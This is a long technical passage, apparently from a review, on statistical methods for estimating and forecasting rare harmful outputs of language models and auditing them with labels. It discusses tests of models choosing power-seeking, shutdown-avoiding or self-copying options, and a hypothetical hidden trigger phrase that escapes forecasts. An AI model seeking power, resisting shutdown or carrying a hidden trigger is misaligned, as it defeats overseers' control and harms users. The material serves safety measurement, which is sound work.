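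The best method depended on how heavily each kind of error was penalized. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting had the lowest error on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination did better than splitting because it tended to overestimate. A company deciding whether to release a model might prefer overestimates, but it would need to know how large they were. This evidence all comes from single tokens in very small models, so neither method is ready to estimate how often a large model writes a dangerous answer.

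### Moving effort to promising partial replies

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* again uses fixed requests and random replies, but samples from the original model rather than a variant. The model writes many replies in parallel, pausing at regular checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the method groups partial replies that seem about equally likely to end in harm. It then copies replies in small groups and drops some from large ones so that each group has roughly the same number, and divides each group's total weight equally among its members.

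Suppose 100 partial replies each start with a weight of 0.01, and 98 look like refusals while two look like the start of a harmful answer. The method keeps 50 of the 98, each now weighing 0.98/50 = 0.0196, and makes 50 copies from the two, each weighing 0.02/50 = 0.0004. If one of those copies ends in harm and none of the other replies do, the estimate is 0.0004. The estimate is unbiased however poor the grouping is, because every token comes from the original model and the weights always add up to 1. But the 50 copies share only two beginnings, so they provide less information than 50 independent replies. If only one beginning in 10,000 leads to harm, a sample of 100 partial replies will usually contain no such beginning to copy.

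The main test estimated how often a model with 33 million parameters, which writes children's stories, produced a toxic story from one particular opening. The reference value was 12.4 in a million, based on about a million stories drawn by ordinary sampling. Each method then made 40 estimates, using 14,336 samples for each. The last column of the table compares each method's precision with that of ordinary sampling, where 2 means that ordinary sampling would need twice as many samples to match it.

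| Method | Average estimate, per million | Standard deviation | Relative efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling (calculated) | 12.4 | 29.4 | 1 |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 16.7 | 37.2 | 0.6 |
| Weighted ensemble, toxicity score only | 18.6 | 47.9 | 0.4 |
| Weighted ensemble, activations then score | 12.9 | 20.0 | 2.2 |

A toxicity score is a poor guide early in a story, when nothing toxic has happened yet. The better version first groups partial stories by the model's activations and switches to the score later. It only about halves the number of samples needed. It was also the best of several versions tried on this opening. Angell and colleagues' method did worse than ordinary sampling, although its own developers might have tuned it better. For every method, the standard deviation is larger than the rate, so the average estimates don't show which method is more accurate.

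The second test used StrongREJECT requests and Llama-3.1-8B, with five runs of 1,024 samples. In three categories with rates between 0.25% and 3.8%, the better weighted ensemble's average estimates differed from the reference by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. The runs varied clearly less than ordinary sampling would have only in the rarest category, requests about illegal goods. In the two more common categories, they varied at least as much. All three rates are at least 25 times the one in ten thousand of our running example, and the method's value for large models at that lower rate is still unknown.

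The better version needs access to the model's activations. The simpler version needs only a judge that can score unfinished replies and a model that can continue them, so an outsider could use it if the developer allowed both.

Weighted ensembles have a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after sampling. In another story test, lowering the toxicity threshold raised the true rate from 44 to 289 in a million. When the existing samples were reused, the versions guided by activations gave estimates of 285 to 295. Angell and colleagues' method gave 121, because a variant tuned to the old definition seldom wrote the milder stories that the new one included. A company that relies on such a variant should retune it and draw new samples whenever it widens its definition of harm.

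## Forecasting behaviours rarer than the test can show: Anthropic's method

Importance sampling measures the risk of requests that the analyst already has. A deployment may bring thousands of times as many requests as the test did, and some of them will be riskier than any in the test. Nobody can sample those in advance, so analysts have to extrapolate. In *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic proposed extrapolating from near misses, which are test requests with a small chance of producing the behaviour.

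### Three measures of deployment risk

The method starts from each test request's harm probability. Let Q(n) be the harm probability that one request in n exceeds. A test of 1,000 requests gives a fair estimate of Q(100) and a rough one of Q(1,000). Jones and colleagues aim to forecast Q(100,000) or beyond, and they derive three measures from the forecast.

*Worst-query risk* is the highest harm probability among n requests, and Q(n) serves as its forecast. *Behaviour frequency* is the share of requests whose harm probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. If Q(n) reaches 50% when n is a million, the behaviour frequency is one in a million. *Aggregate risk* is the chance that at least one reply is harmful when the model answers each of n requests once:

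1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

The measures can give very different results. If each of 10,000 requests has a harm probability of 1%, the worst-query risk is 1% and the behaviour frequency at a 50% threshold is zero, yet the model will give about 100 harmful replies. Prevalence, which we use in the rest of our running example, corresponds to the average harm probability.

### Extending a line through ten points

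The analyst converts each harm probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. About i requests in m score at least as high as the i-th highest of m test requests. For the ten highest scores, the analyst fits the straight line

ln(share of requests at or above the score) = a × score + b.

Setting the share to 1/n gives a forecast score of −(ln n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability. If the line is right, −ln p shrinks by the same factor every time the number of requests grows tenfold.

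Suppose the company in our example tests 1,000 requests, and the ten highest scores lie exactly on a line. The highest harm probability is one in 10,000 and the tenth-highest is one in a million.

| One request in | −ln p | Score | Harm probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Tenth-highest in the test |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 | Highest in the test |
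| 10,000 | 6.1 | −1.81 | 1 in 464 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | −1.00 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in the number of requests cuts −ln p by a third. The forecast worst-query risk for 100,000 requests is therefore about 1.7%, and one request in 2.6 million should have a harm probability above 10%. Averaging over the whole line gives a prevalence of about 1.3 in a million. The aggregate risk is 12% for 100,000 requests and 74% for a million. If each of the 1,000 test requests had received one clean reply, the rule of three would have given only an upper limit of 3 in 1,000, more than 2,000 times the estimated prevalence. But about 91% of that estimate comes from requests rarer than one in 1,000, where the company has hardly any data.

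Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For many distributions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns. In one of them, the Gumbel pattern, the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues chose this score by analogy with language-model training, where the error falls predictably as developers use more compute. Taking the riskiest of n requests is also a kind of optimisation, so they expected a similar pattern. These are reasons to try the method, but the evidence for it has to come from tests.

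### Forecasts for 19 dangerous substances

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. For each substance, a version of Claude without the usual safeguards wrote 100,000 requests. The team drew test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests, forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared the forecasts with the measured values. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, all from 2024.

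For comparison, the team fitted a log-normal distribution to −ln p, which means fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table shows the typical factor by which each forecast was off, calculated from the average error on a logarithmic scale.

| Measure | Line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 47× | 235× |
| Behaviour frequency | 6× | 4,500× |
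| Aggregate risk (tests of 1,000) | 19× | 330× |

The worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of 47, so the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least about 2,500 on average. Many of these misses probably concern probabilities too small to matter, since forecast and measured probabilities differed by less than two percentage points on average. Larger tests helped. When the team forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

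The line was too low in 34% of cases and the log-normal fit was too low in 72%. Jones and colleagues expected an unbiased method to be too low half the time. Even a perfect value of Q(n) would be too low 63% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of n requests exceeds it. The line therefore tends to be too high, which is the safer error for a release decision.

Most of these measurements were proxies. The worst-query and aggregate tests used the probability of one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, although a model could convey it in many other ways. The behaviour-frequency test used the probability of one revealing keyword given the words before it in the sentence, which assumes that an attacker can write the start of the model's reply. Both probabilities take little compute because the analyst can calculate them from the model's token probabilities without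 generating replies.

A smaller test of Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to real use. The team sampled 100 to 500 replies per request and counted those containing the keyword. The worst-query forecasts were off by a factor of only 1.5, but this test was easier because 500 replies are too few to measure probabilities far below one in 500. In our example, even the riskiest of the 1,000 requests would usually produce no harmful reply in 500 attempts. Angell and colleagues criticise the reliance on hand-crafted proxies, which importance sampling could replace.

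### Power-seeking in multiple-choice answers

A second group of tests used ordinary instructions instead of requests for dangerous information. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model to act as, for example, a sales or medical assistant. They then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer 107 two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The harm probability was the probability that the model chose the misaligned option.

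The line's worst-query forecasts missed by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. In the cases that matter most, where no test prompt made the misaligned answer more likely than not, the line missed by 14 points and the log-normal fit by 18. When the team combined the answers to ten random questions into one score, the line's advantage nearly disappeared. The questions are also a proxy, since a model may pick the power-seeking option in a quiz but not seek power when it has real tools, or may seek power without ever picking that option.

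### Whether ten points can fix the shape of the tail

All the forecasts depend on a slope estimated from ten requests, and the riskiest one strongly affects it. In our example, if the riskiest test request had a harm probability of one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, refitting the line would raise the forecast for 100,000 requests from 1.7% to 14%. Even if the original line is exactly right, a test of 1,000 requests has about an 18% chance of including one at least that risky.

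Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, traced part of the upward bias to the ranking, which treats the riskiest of 1,000 requests as a one-in-1,000 request. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, it is closer to one in 1,800, while the tenth-riskiest is close to its assigned one in 100, so the line rises too fast. Other ways of assigning the shares remove this bias, but the random error remains.

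The tail may also curve. The *tail index* describes its shape and is zero for a straight line, positive if extreme scores grow faster and negative if they level off. With ten points, the standard error of the tail index is roughly 0.3, so we can't distinguish well between indices of −0.3, zero and +0.3. In our example, if the slope at the one-in-100 request stays the same, an index of −0.3 would lower the forecast for 100,000 requests from one in 60 to one in 3,900, and an index of +0.3 would raise it to 79%.

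Better tests of fit do not solve this. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured the toxicity of models' replies and compared one model with and without random noise added to its inputs. With 2,000 prompts and 100 extreme replies per condition, the tail index seemed to differ by 0.28, and the fitted curves passed a standard test of fit. With 30,000 prompts per condition, the difference shrank to 0.009. Zhou calculates that reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 takes at least 1,570 extreme replies per condition.

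The same study gives some indirect support for a straight tail. After a suitable transformation of the toxicity scores, the tail index was between −0.18 and 0 for all four models. But two of the four intervals excluded zero, and the scores were for single replies, so harm probabilities may behave differently.

### A trigger outside the fitted tail

The forecast fails more seriously when the riskiest requests differ in kind from those in the test. Suppose one request in 50,000 contains a phrase that always makes the model misbehave, while all other requests follow the line in our example exactly. A test of 1,000 requests has a 98% chance of missing the phrase. The ten points would then fit the line perfectly, and the company would forecast a worst-query risk of 1.7% among 100,000 requests. In fact, there is an 86% chance that at least one of those requests contains the phrase, which would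 make the worst-query risk 100%. The true prevalence is about 21 in a million, 16 times the forecast.

The test and deployment requests come from the same distribution here, so matching them more closely would not help. A larger test would, but it would need about 150,000 requests for a 95% chance of including the phrase. The ten scores contain no information about the phrase, so no statistical check on them can reveal it.

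Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts can also be too low on natural data. They took toxic prompts from WildChat and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. This differs from the overestimates in Anthropic's tests, where one model wrote all the requests for a substance from the same instructions. Real users' prompts are more varied, so they seem more likely to include a rare kind that breaks the pattern the forecast relies on.

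They also tried training the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the average squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The training needs a large set of requests that includes the rare kind, so it can't prepare a model for a trigger nobody knows about. In one version without a safeguard, the training improved the forecasts but raised the highest probability of leaking the password from about 11% to over 50%.

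If deployment requests come from a different distribution, the forecast describes the wrong population. Jones and colleagues suggest using past traffic or a small public trial, but acknowledge that attackers adapt to a new model. They also tested extrapolations over at most about three orders of magnitude, whereas a company forecasting from 1,000 requests to a billion would be extrapolating over six.

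### Littlewood and Strigini on failure-free testing

Engineers faced the same problem with aircraft software, where a common requirement was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that testing could not show that a program met such a requirement.

Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the analyst began by considering every failure rate equally plausible. The updated belief about the rate λ is then proportional to e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours, e^(−λt), over this belief gives

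chance of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After any clean run, the next run of the same length therefore has a 50% chance of also being clean. For a 50% chance that the next billion hours will be clean, we would need a billion hours of clean testing, or about 114,000 years. If our company finds no harm in 10,000 random interactions, the same formula gives only a 1% chance that the next million will be clean.

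An analyst who has good reason to expect reliability can start from a more favourable belief, but Littlewood and Strigini show that a short test adds very little to it. The analyst can conclude after 1,000 hours without failure that a program has an even chance of surviving a million only if they put that chance at about 46% before the test. Nearly all the confidence comes from the prior belief, so the company would have to justify that belief with other evidence.

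They considered several kinds of evidence that could be added to clean tests. A good record with similar products helps only modestly. If a development method has succeeded five times out of five and the analyst started with no opinion, the chance of success next time is 6/7, or 86%. The new product also has to resemble the old ones, and there was no accepted way to measure how similar two programs are. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the system, which may not match the real one. Combining such evidence with clean tests raises confidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

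A practical alternative is to design the system around the model so that no single component has to be that reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which developers could never claim a failure probability lower than one in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software, so a plant needs separate protection as well. An AI company could similarly add a filter. If the model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 interactions and the filter misses one dangerous answer in 100, a dangerous answer gets through once in a million interactions. But this calculation requires the filter to have that miss rate on the dangerous answers this model actually gives. Independently written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and a model and its filter may do so too.

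Anthropic's method partly avoids the 1993 argument because it measures how close each test came to failure, not only whether it passed. This helps only if risk changes smoothly from common requests to rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini warned that this isn't guaranteed in software, where a specific combination of inputs can cause a failure without any gradual build-up. The secret phrase is an example.

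### Interpolating towards an unsafe model

Another kind of extrapolation keeps the request fixed and changes the model. In 2026, Pernice and Aranguri proposed mixing a model with a less safe variant, measuring how often a failure occurs in mixtures where it is common, and extending the trend back to the original model. They used Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a version of it modified to stop refusing requests. At each token, they took a weighted average of the two models' logits, the numbers that determine the probability of each possible next token.

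When the rate of harmful replies was below 50%, its logarithm was roughly linear in the original model's share of the mixture. Suppose the rate is 10% at a share of 0.4 and 1% at a share of 0.6. Extending the line gives 0.1% at 0.8 and 0.01% at 1, which is the original model itself.

Pernice and Aranguri took requests that got no harmful reply from the original model in 100 attempts, and tried to predict which would get one within 100,000. Their method separated the two groups as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many replies. It also beat importance sampling, though they used a simple version that drew every reply from the unsafe variant. This is good evidence that the method can rank requests by risk, but the ranking could be correct even if every estimated rate were wrong.

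Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, checked the rates themselves. They studied short coding tasks in which Qwen3-8B sometimes writes insecure code, and compared versions of the model from before and after security training. They made the failures common by reversing the change that training had made and exaggerating the reversal. They then labelled 1,024 replies from one such amplified model, which gave them both a starting point and a slope for the line. For each failing reply, the token probabilities show how quickly that reply becomes more likely as the amplification increases, and the average over failing replies estimates the slope.

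Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct counts. One was about eight times too low, and one was five times too high. The lowest rates were a few in 100,000, where direct counting can take hundreds of thousands of replies. This is much stronger evidence than the ranking test, but it covers only one model and short pieces of code. Every case had at least five directly observed failures, so nobody has checked the method on rates too low to count.

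The team also applied importance sampling to the same labelled replies. It was usually more accurate than extrapolation when the amplified model produced the same kinds of failure as the target. When the amplified model rarely did so, importance sampling gave estimates up to 77 times too low, while extrapolation was within a factor of about 1.3 in the worst case. The estimate that was eight times too low also came from a task where the amplified model rarely wrote the target's failing programs. A large gap between the two estimates is therefore a useful warning, but both can be wrong at once.

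Like importance sampling, interpolation needs a less safe variant of the model and both models' token probabilities, which outsiders seldom have. It also estimates risk only for the requests in the test. The company could use interpolation to estimate each request's harm probability and then apply Anthropic's method to forecast the risk of a larger deployment. That would combine two extrapolations, each assuming a straight line, and neither would detect a secret phrase missing from the test requests.

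## The designs compared on one labelling budget

The table compares four ways of drawing a sample for the company in our example, which has a budget of 10,000 labels and a log of 1,000,000 interactions, 100 of them harmful. The standard errors are shares of the true rate. To calculate them, we assume that every label is correct and that the 1% of interactions with the highest risk scores contain 80 of the 100 harmful ones.

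| Design | What it needs | Main source of bias | Standard error | How it fails | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | A log and a random draw | Differences between the log and real use | 100% | Finds no case 37% of the time | OpenAI's deployment simulation |
| Stratified | A risk score for every item | Reusing pilot labels in the estimate | 53% | The low band comes up empty 85% of the time | Comment moderation (Wei and colleagues) |
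| Importance | A score and each item's exact chance of selection | Discarding high results as outliers | 53% with the best weights, 100% in proportion to risk | One low-scoring case decides the estimate | Pinterest (Dobi and colleagues) |
| Active | A surrogate model and a record of every draw | Leaving out the weights, or stopping early | 54% with 80% uniform draws, 445% with none | The surrogate is confident about cases it misjudges | Card-fraud data (Wu and colleagues) |

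The three designs that use a score are almost equally precise at their best settings, because the same 20 low-scoring cases limit all of them. Stratified sampling seems the best default because it is the easiest to check. Importance sampling is worth the extra bookkeeping mainly when some items get far more views than others. Active testing adds little at this rate, because even with LURE its best version is mostly a uniform sample.

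### Screening and verifying

In a fifth design, experts first check the judge's 1,090 flags and confirm 90, as before. The remaining 8,910 labels go to a random sample of the 998,910 unflagged interactions.

This design is stratified sampling with two bands, and the experts label every interaction in one of them. Sampling error comes only from the 10 harmful interactions that the judge missed, so the standard error falls to 33% of the true total.

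Statisticians call this a two-phase design. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) credits Begg and Greenes with showing in 1983 that checking cases selectively, based on a first screen, biases the results unless the analysis accounts for the selection. If the company's experts read only the interactions the judge flagged, they would find no harmful ones it had missed, and the judge's recall would appear to be 100%.

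The unflagged sample guards against this, but about 91% of the time it will contain none of the 10 missed cases. The company will then estimate a total of 90, with a reported standard error of zero. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on missed cases is 3/8,910 × 998,910, or about 336, more than three times the true total. The company can therefore say that its log contains at least 90 harmful interactions and probably no more than 426.

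Showing that there are at most 10 misses per million would take about 300,000 labels, all of them clean, which is 30 times the budget. The company would probably not get a clean result even then, because the log contains 10 missed cases and a random sample of 300,000 unflagged interactions would include at least one of them about 97% of the time.

Lawyers have the same problem when they use software to search millions of documents for a court case. They sample the unread documents to estimate how many are relevant. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation on the number 2399", the sample size that gives a margin of error of two percentage points. In the company's log, two percentage points is about 20,000 interactions.

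A real detector may also raise more false alarms than our judge. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which Claude writes a short safety assessment of each conversation right after replying. It flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. That is useful for finding misuse, but at the same false-positive rate our company would get about 10,000 false alarms, which would use up the whole budget. The 78% also measures agreement with another classifier, so it doesn't account for harmful conversations that both missed.

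### Graded scores

If the judge gives a score instead of a yes or no, the company can label a larger share of the unflagged interactions that scored highest. Suppose 8 of the 10 missed cases are in the highest-scoring 1% of unflagged interactions. The best split puts about 1,490 labels in that 1% and 7,420 in the rest, which reduces the standard error from 33% to 18%.

However, the upper limit gets slightly worse. If none of the 7,420 interactions labelled in the lowest band is harmful, that band could still contain 400 harmful interactions. Scores make the estimate more precise when they correctly indicate where the missed cases are, but the upper limit has to hold even if the scores are wrong.

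### A second detector

Another approach, called *capture–recapture*, is to run two detectors and see how much their findings overlap. The method comes from ecology, according to *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022). Biologists catch some animals, mark them, release them and later catch a second group. If half of the second group have marks, the first catch probably included about half of the population.

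If the first detector finds n₁ confirmed cases, the second finds n₂, and m cases appear in both lists, the estimated total is

N̂ = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose the company's second detector finds 60 harmful interactions, 54 of which the judge had also flagged.

| | Second detector finds it | Second detector misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge finds it | 54 | 36 |
| Judge misses it | 6 | Unknown |

The estimated total is 90 × 60 / 54 = 100 cases, so both detectors missed about four. Chapman's version, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, corrects for small counts and gives almost the same total, with a 95% interval of about 95 to 105. If the second detector has the same false-positive rate as the judge, checking both sets of flags takes only about 2,100 labels.

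This method needs far fewer than 300,000 labels, but it assumes that the detectors miss cases independently. If the log also contained 100 harmful conversations written in a code that both detectors miss, every count in the table would be the same and the estimate would still be 100, but the true total would be 200.

Language models often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers and compared their errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. A panel of ten smaller judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

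If two detectors each had 90% recall and their misses had a correlation of 0.56, about 6 of the 100 harmful interactions would escape both, instead of the 1 expected if their misses were independent. Capture–recapture would estimate that only 0.2 had escaped. Shared blind spots increase the overlap between the detectors' catches, which lowers the estimate and narrows its interval.

Choosing a second detector from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between frontier judges from one provider and from several. Even a different type of judge may make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different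 kind of grading model. The most encouraging result is Hossain and colleagues' error correlation of only 0.07 between frontier and small open models. But their judges were choosing between two answers, and misses of rare harms may be correlated differently.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture–recapture where the true total was known. The experiment replayed recorded sessions of AI agents, about 330 actions at a time, and repeatedly shut down the software that delivered the logs. Two of the records were activity logs that the same outage interrupted. With those two alone, Chapman's 95% interval contained the true number of actions in only 10 of 277 runs, and the estimates were 54 actions too low on average. When Theodoro combined the activity logs into one list and compared it with a different kind of record, the final state of the system,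 the interval contained the truth in 250 runs. A wider interval chosen in advance did so in 269. (The 277 runs exclude 23 that had technical faults.)

Theodoro also simulated losses that depended on the type of action. Losing a fifth more of the actions not visible in the final state cut the share of intervals containing the true value from about 95% to 19%, but barely changed their width. Since nothing in the output revealed the problem, analysts have to check independence by examining how the detectors work.

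For an AI company, a different kind of record might be victim reports or patterns in account behaviour. Only a random sample is certain to be independent of the first list, but 10,000 random labels would find only one case on average. Capture–recapture seems safest as a way to discover that cases are missing. If the estimate is well above the number already found, the company should keep looking, but an estimate close to that number is weak evidence that it has found every case.

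*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses a related estimator to decide when people can stop reading documents. The more cautious version of the method uses the 95% interval instead of the estimate. The method did well in simulations, but a company that used it to decide when to stop looking for dangerous answers would be relying on the independence assumption for the decision where that assumption matters most.

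### Pooling over time

The company could also repeat the exercise every week. After 34 weeks it would have about 303,000 labels on unflagged interactions, and at the current rate it would expect to have found three missed cases. The standard error of the average rate over the period would be about 6%.

If all those labels were clean, the upper limit would be 10 missed cases per million interactions. But that still allows up to 340 cases in 34 million interactions, and all of them could have happened in the same week. The model is also unlikely to go unchanged for that long. The traffic in OpenAI's deployment simulation covered about eight months and came from four successive models. Pooling the labels is suitable for estimating a long-run average, but each new model needs its own estimate.

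### When some labels cost more

Neyman allocation needs a small change when labels differ in price. If a label in band h costs kₕ, the best number of labels is proportional to

Wₕ × σₕ / √kₕ,

so a band whose labels cost nine times as much gets a third as many labels as it otherwise would.

Suppose a label costs $9 in the top band, where a biologist has to read the interaction, and $1 in the low band. With a budget of $10,000, the original 17% split would buy about 4,280 labels and give a standard error of 81%. The cost-based split would buy about 420 labels in the top band and 6,240 in the low band, and give a standard error of 71%.

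### Judge labels or expert labels

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out how to divide a budget between a cheap rater and an expensive one. The cheap rater labels every sampled item, and the expensive one labels a random share of them. They combine the two sets of labels using prediction-powered inference. If V is the variance of the true label and E is the cheap rater's average squared error, the best share to send to the expensive rater is

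√( (cheap cost / expensive cost) × E / (V − E) ).

When E is close to V or larger, the cheap rater is no help and the expensive one should label everything.

One test estimated how often GPT-4's answers beat Claude 2.1's, with a small model as the cheap rater and a larger one as the expensive rater. A version of the method that sent more of the difficult items to the larger model needed about 40% of the usual budget for the same precision. Its settings came from comparisons between other models. The gains were smaller when the settings were estimated from the first 200 examples instead.

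The saving depends on how common the outcome is. For yes-or-no labels, E is the judge's overall error rate and V is roughly the prevalence. Our judge's error rate is about 0.1%, ten times the prevalence, so under the formula experts would label everything. The judge would be useful if it raised a hundredth as many false alarms. Dobi and colleagues report that model labels cost about 95% less than human ones at Pinterest. With the improved judge at that relative price, experts would label 11% of the sampled items, and the company would need about 42% of the usual budget.

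The version that favours difficult items can still use our original judge. This version sends each item to an expert with a probability proportional to the square root of the judge's expected error on it, up to a maximum of 1. If that probability depends only on the judge's verdict, experts check every item the judge flags and about 7.5% of the rest. This is the same as screening and verifying, except that the budget now includes the cost of the judge.

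If judging an interaction costs a twentieth as much as an expert label, running the judge on the whole log would cost as much as 50,000 expert labels. The company could afford to screen only about 79,000 interactions, and the standard error would be about 53%, no better than with two bands. If judging costs a thousandth as much as an expert label, the company could screen the whole log for the price of 1,000 expert labels, and the standard error would be 35%. Anthropic's self-assessment is cheap because the model has already processed the conversation and adds only a few words, so a developer may be able to screen its own traffic more cheaply than outsiders can.

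Teams can also spend too little on expert labels. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, used a small set of trusted labels to convert a judge's scores into estimates of answer quality. A trusted label cost 16 times as much as a judge's score. When 5% of the items had trusted labels, about 90% of the variance in the estimates came from uncertainty in the conversion. Their square-root rule puts the best share of items with trusted labels at about 17%, which would reduce the variance by about a quarter at the same total cost. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends collecting more of the human ratings on the kinds of item where the judge is hardest to predict.

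### More items or repeat labels

Labelling every item three times would be a poor use of the company's budget, because it would shrink a uniform sample from 10,000 interactions to 3,333 and raise the standard error from 100% to 173%.

Repeat labels are much more valuable for positive results. In the earlier case, experts wrongly confirmed 50 of the judge's false alarms. Having a second expert recheck all 140 reported cases takes only 140 labels and removes all but two or three of those 50, if the two experts' mistakes are independent.

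Comparisons on subjective questions need more raters per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) studied how many people should rate each item when raters differ in their habits, such as consistent strictness. Allowing for these habits raised the best number from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on a dataset of toxic comments. That many raters makes sense for measuring how a varied public sees an answer, but would be excessive for instructions that an expert can test against a written rule.

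A judge can also give different answers for the same item on repeat calls. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) allocates more repeat calls to items whose scores vary most. This reduces random variation but doesn't correct consistent errors, such as misinterpreting a coded request the same way every time.

### Pilots and a reserved random sample

Small pilots don't help divide the budget between raters, just as they didn't help divide it between score bands. There is a 98% chance that the first 200 labels would contain no harmful interactions, in which case the company would estimate V as zero and the formula would fail. Labels from previous weeks are a better guide. In the first week, a cautious guess at the rate in each band is probably better than spending a tenth of the budget on a pilot.

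The company should always reserve some labels for a random sample selected without using any scores. Reserving 1,000 of the 8,910 labels for this would raise the error from 33% to at most 35%. The sample would be far too small to measure the target behaviour, but it would have a 96% chance of including at least one example of a problem that affects one interaction in 300. It can reveal a common kind of harm that the judge was never designed to recognise. If the company already samples unflagged interactions uniformly, that sample serves this purpose.

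### A procedure

1. Define the behaviour, the population, the period and the unit, such as a turn, a conversation or a view. Write down how to label borderline cases.
2. Compare the log with the population, and list the traffic that it leaves out.
3. Decide what the result has to support. An estimate within 20%, a limit on missed cases and a comparison between models need different numbers of labels.
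4. Freeze the model version, the judge, the risk score and the bands. Give the red team a separate budget.
5. Divide the labels using results from earlier periods and the cost of each label. Set a minimum for the low band, reserve a random sample and fix the total number of labels.
6. Draw the sample, and store each item's inclusion probability and score. Dobi and colleagues also keep the versions of the policy, prompt and judge, so that Pinterest can audit any published number.
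7. Mix flagged and unflagged items, add seeded cases and hide the judge's verdict from the labellers. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that when reviewers know or can guess how someone has already classified a document, there is no limit to how wrong the resulting estimate can be.
8. Have a second expert check every positive label, and settle disagreements before anyone calculates the rate.
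9. Calculate the weighted estimate and its interval. Keep correctly labelled items in the sample however large their weights are, and calculate a separate upper limit for any band without cases.
10. Before replacing the risk score, produce one estimate with the old version and one with the new. They should agree to within sampling error.

### What a published rate should disclose

After screening and verifying, our company could report 90 confirmed cases among 1,090 flagged interactions, none in a random 8,910 of the other 998,910, and a 95% upper limit of 336 missed cases. Readers would learn much more from this than from a rate of 90 per million. A full disclosure would also include:

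- the population, dates, unit and model version, and any traffic that the log excludes;
- the definition of the behaviour, with the rate both including and excluding disputed cases;
- the size of each band, the number of labels in it and the number of confirmed cases;
- the method behind the interval, and whether it allows for labelling errors as well as sampling error;
- who or what labelled the items, with the measured recall and false-positive rate and the kind of items used to measure them;
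- the largest contribution that any single item made to the estimate;
- whether the company fixed the number of labels in advance, and any corrections it made after seeing the results;
- changes to the rules, judge or sampling since the previous report, with an estimate of how much each one moved the rate.
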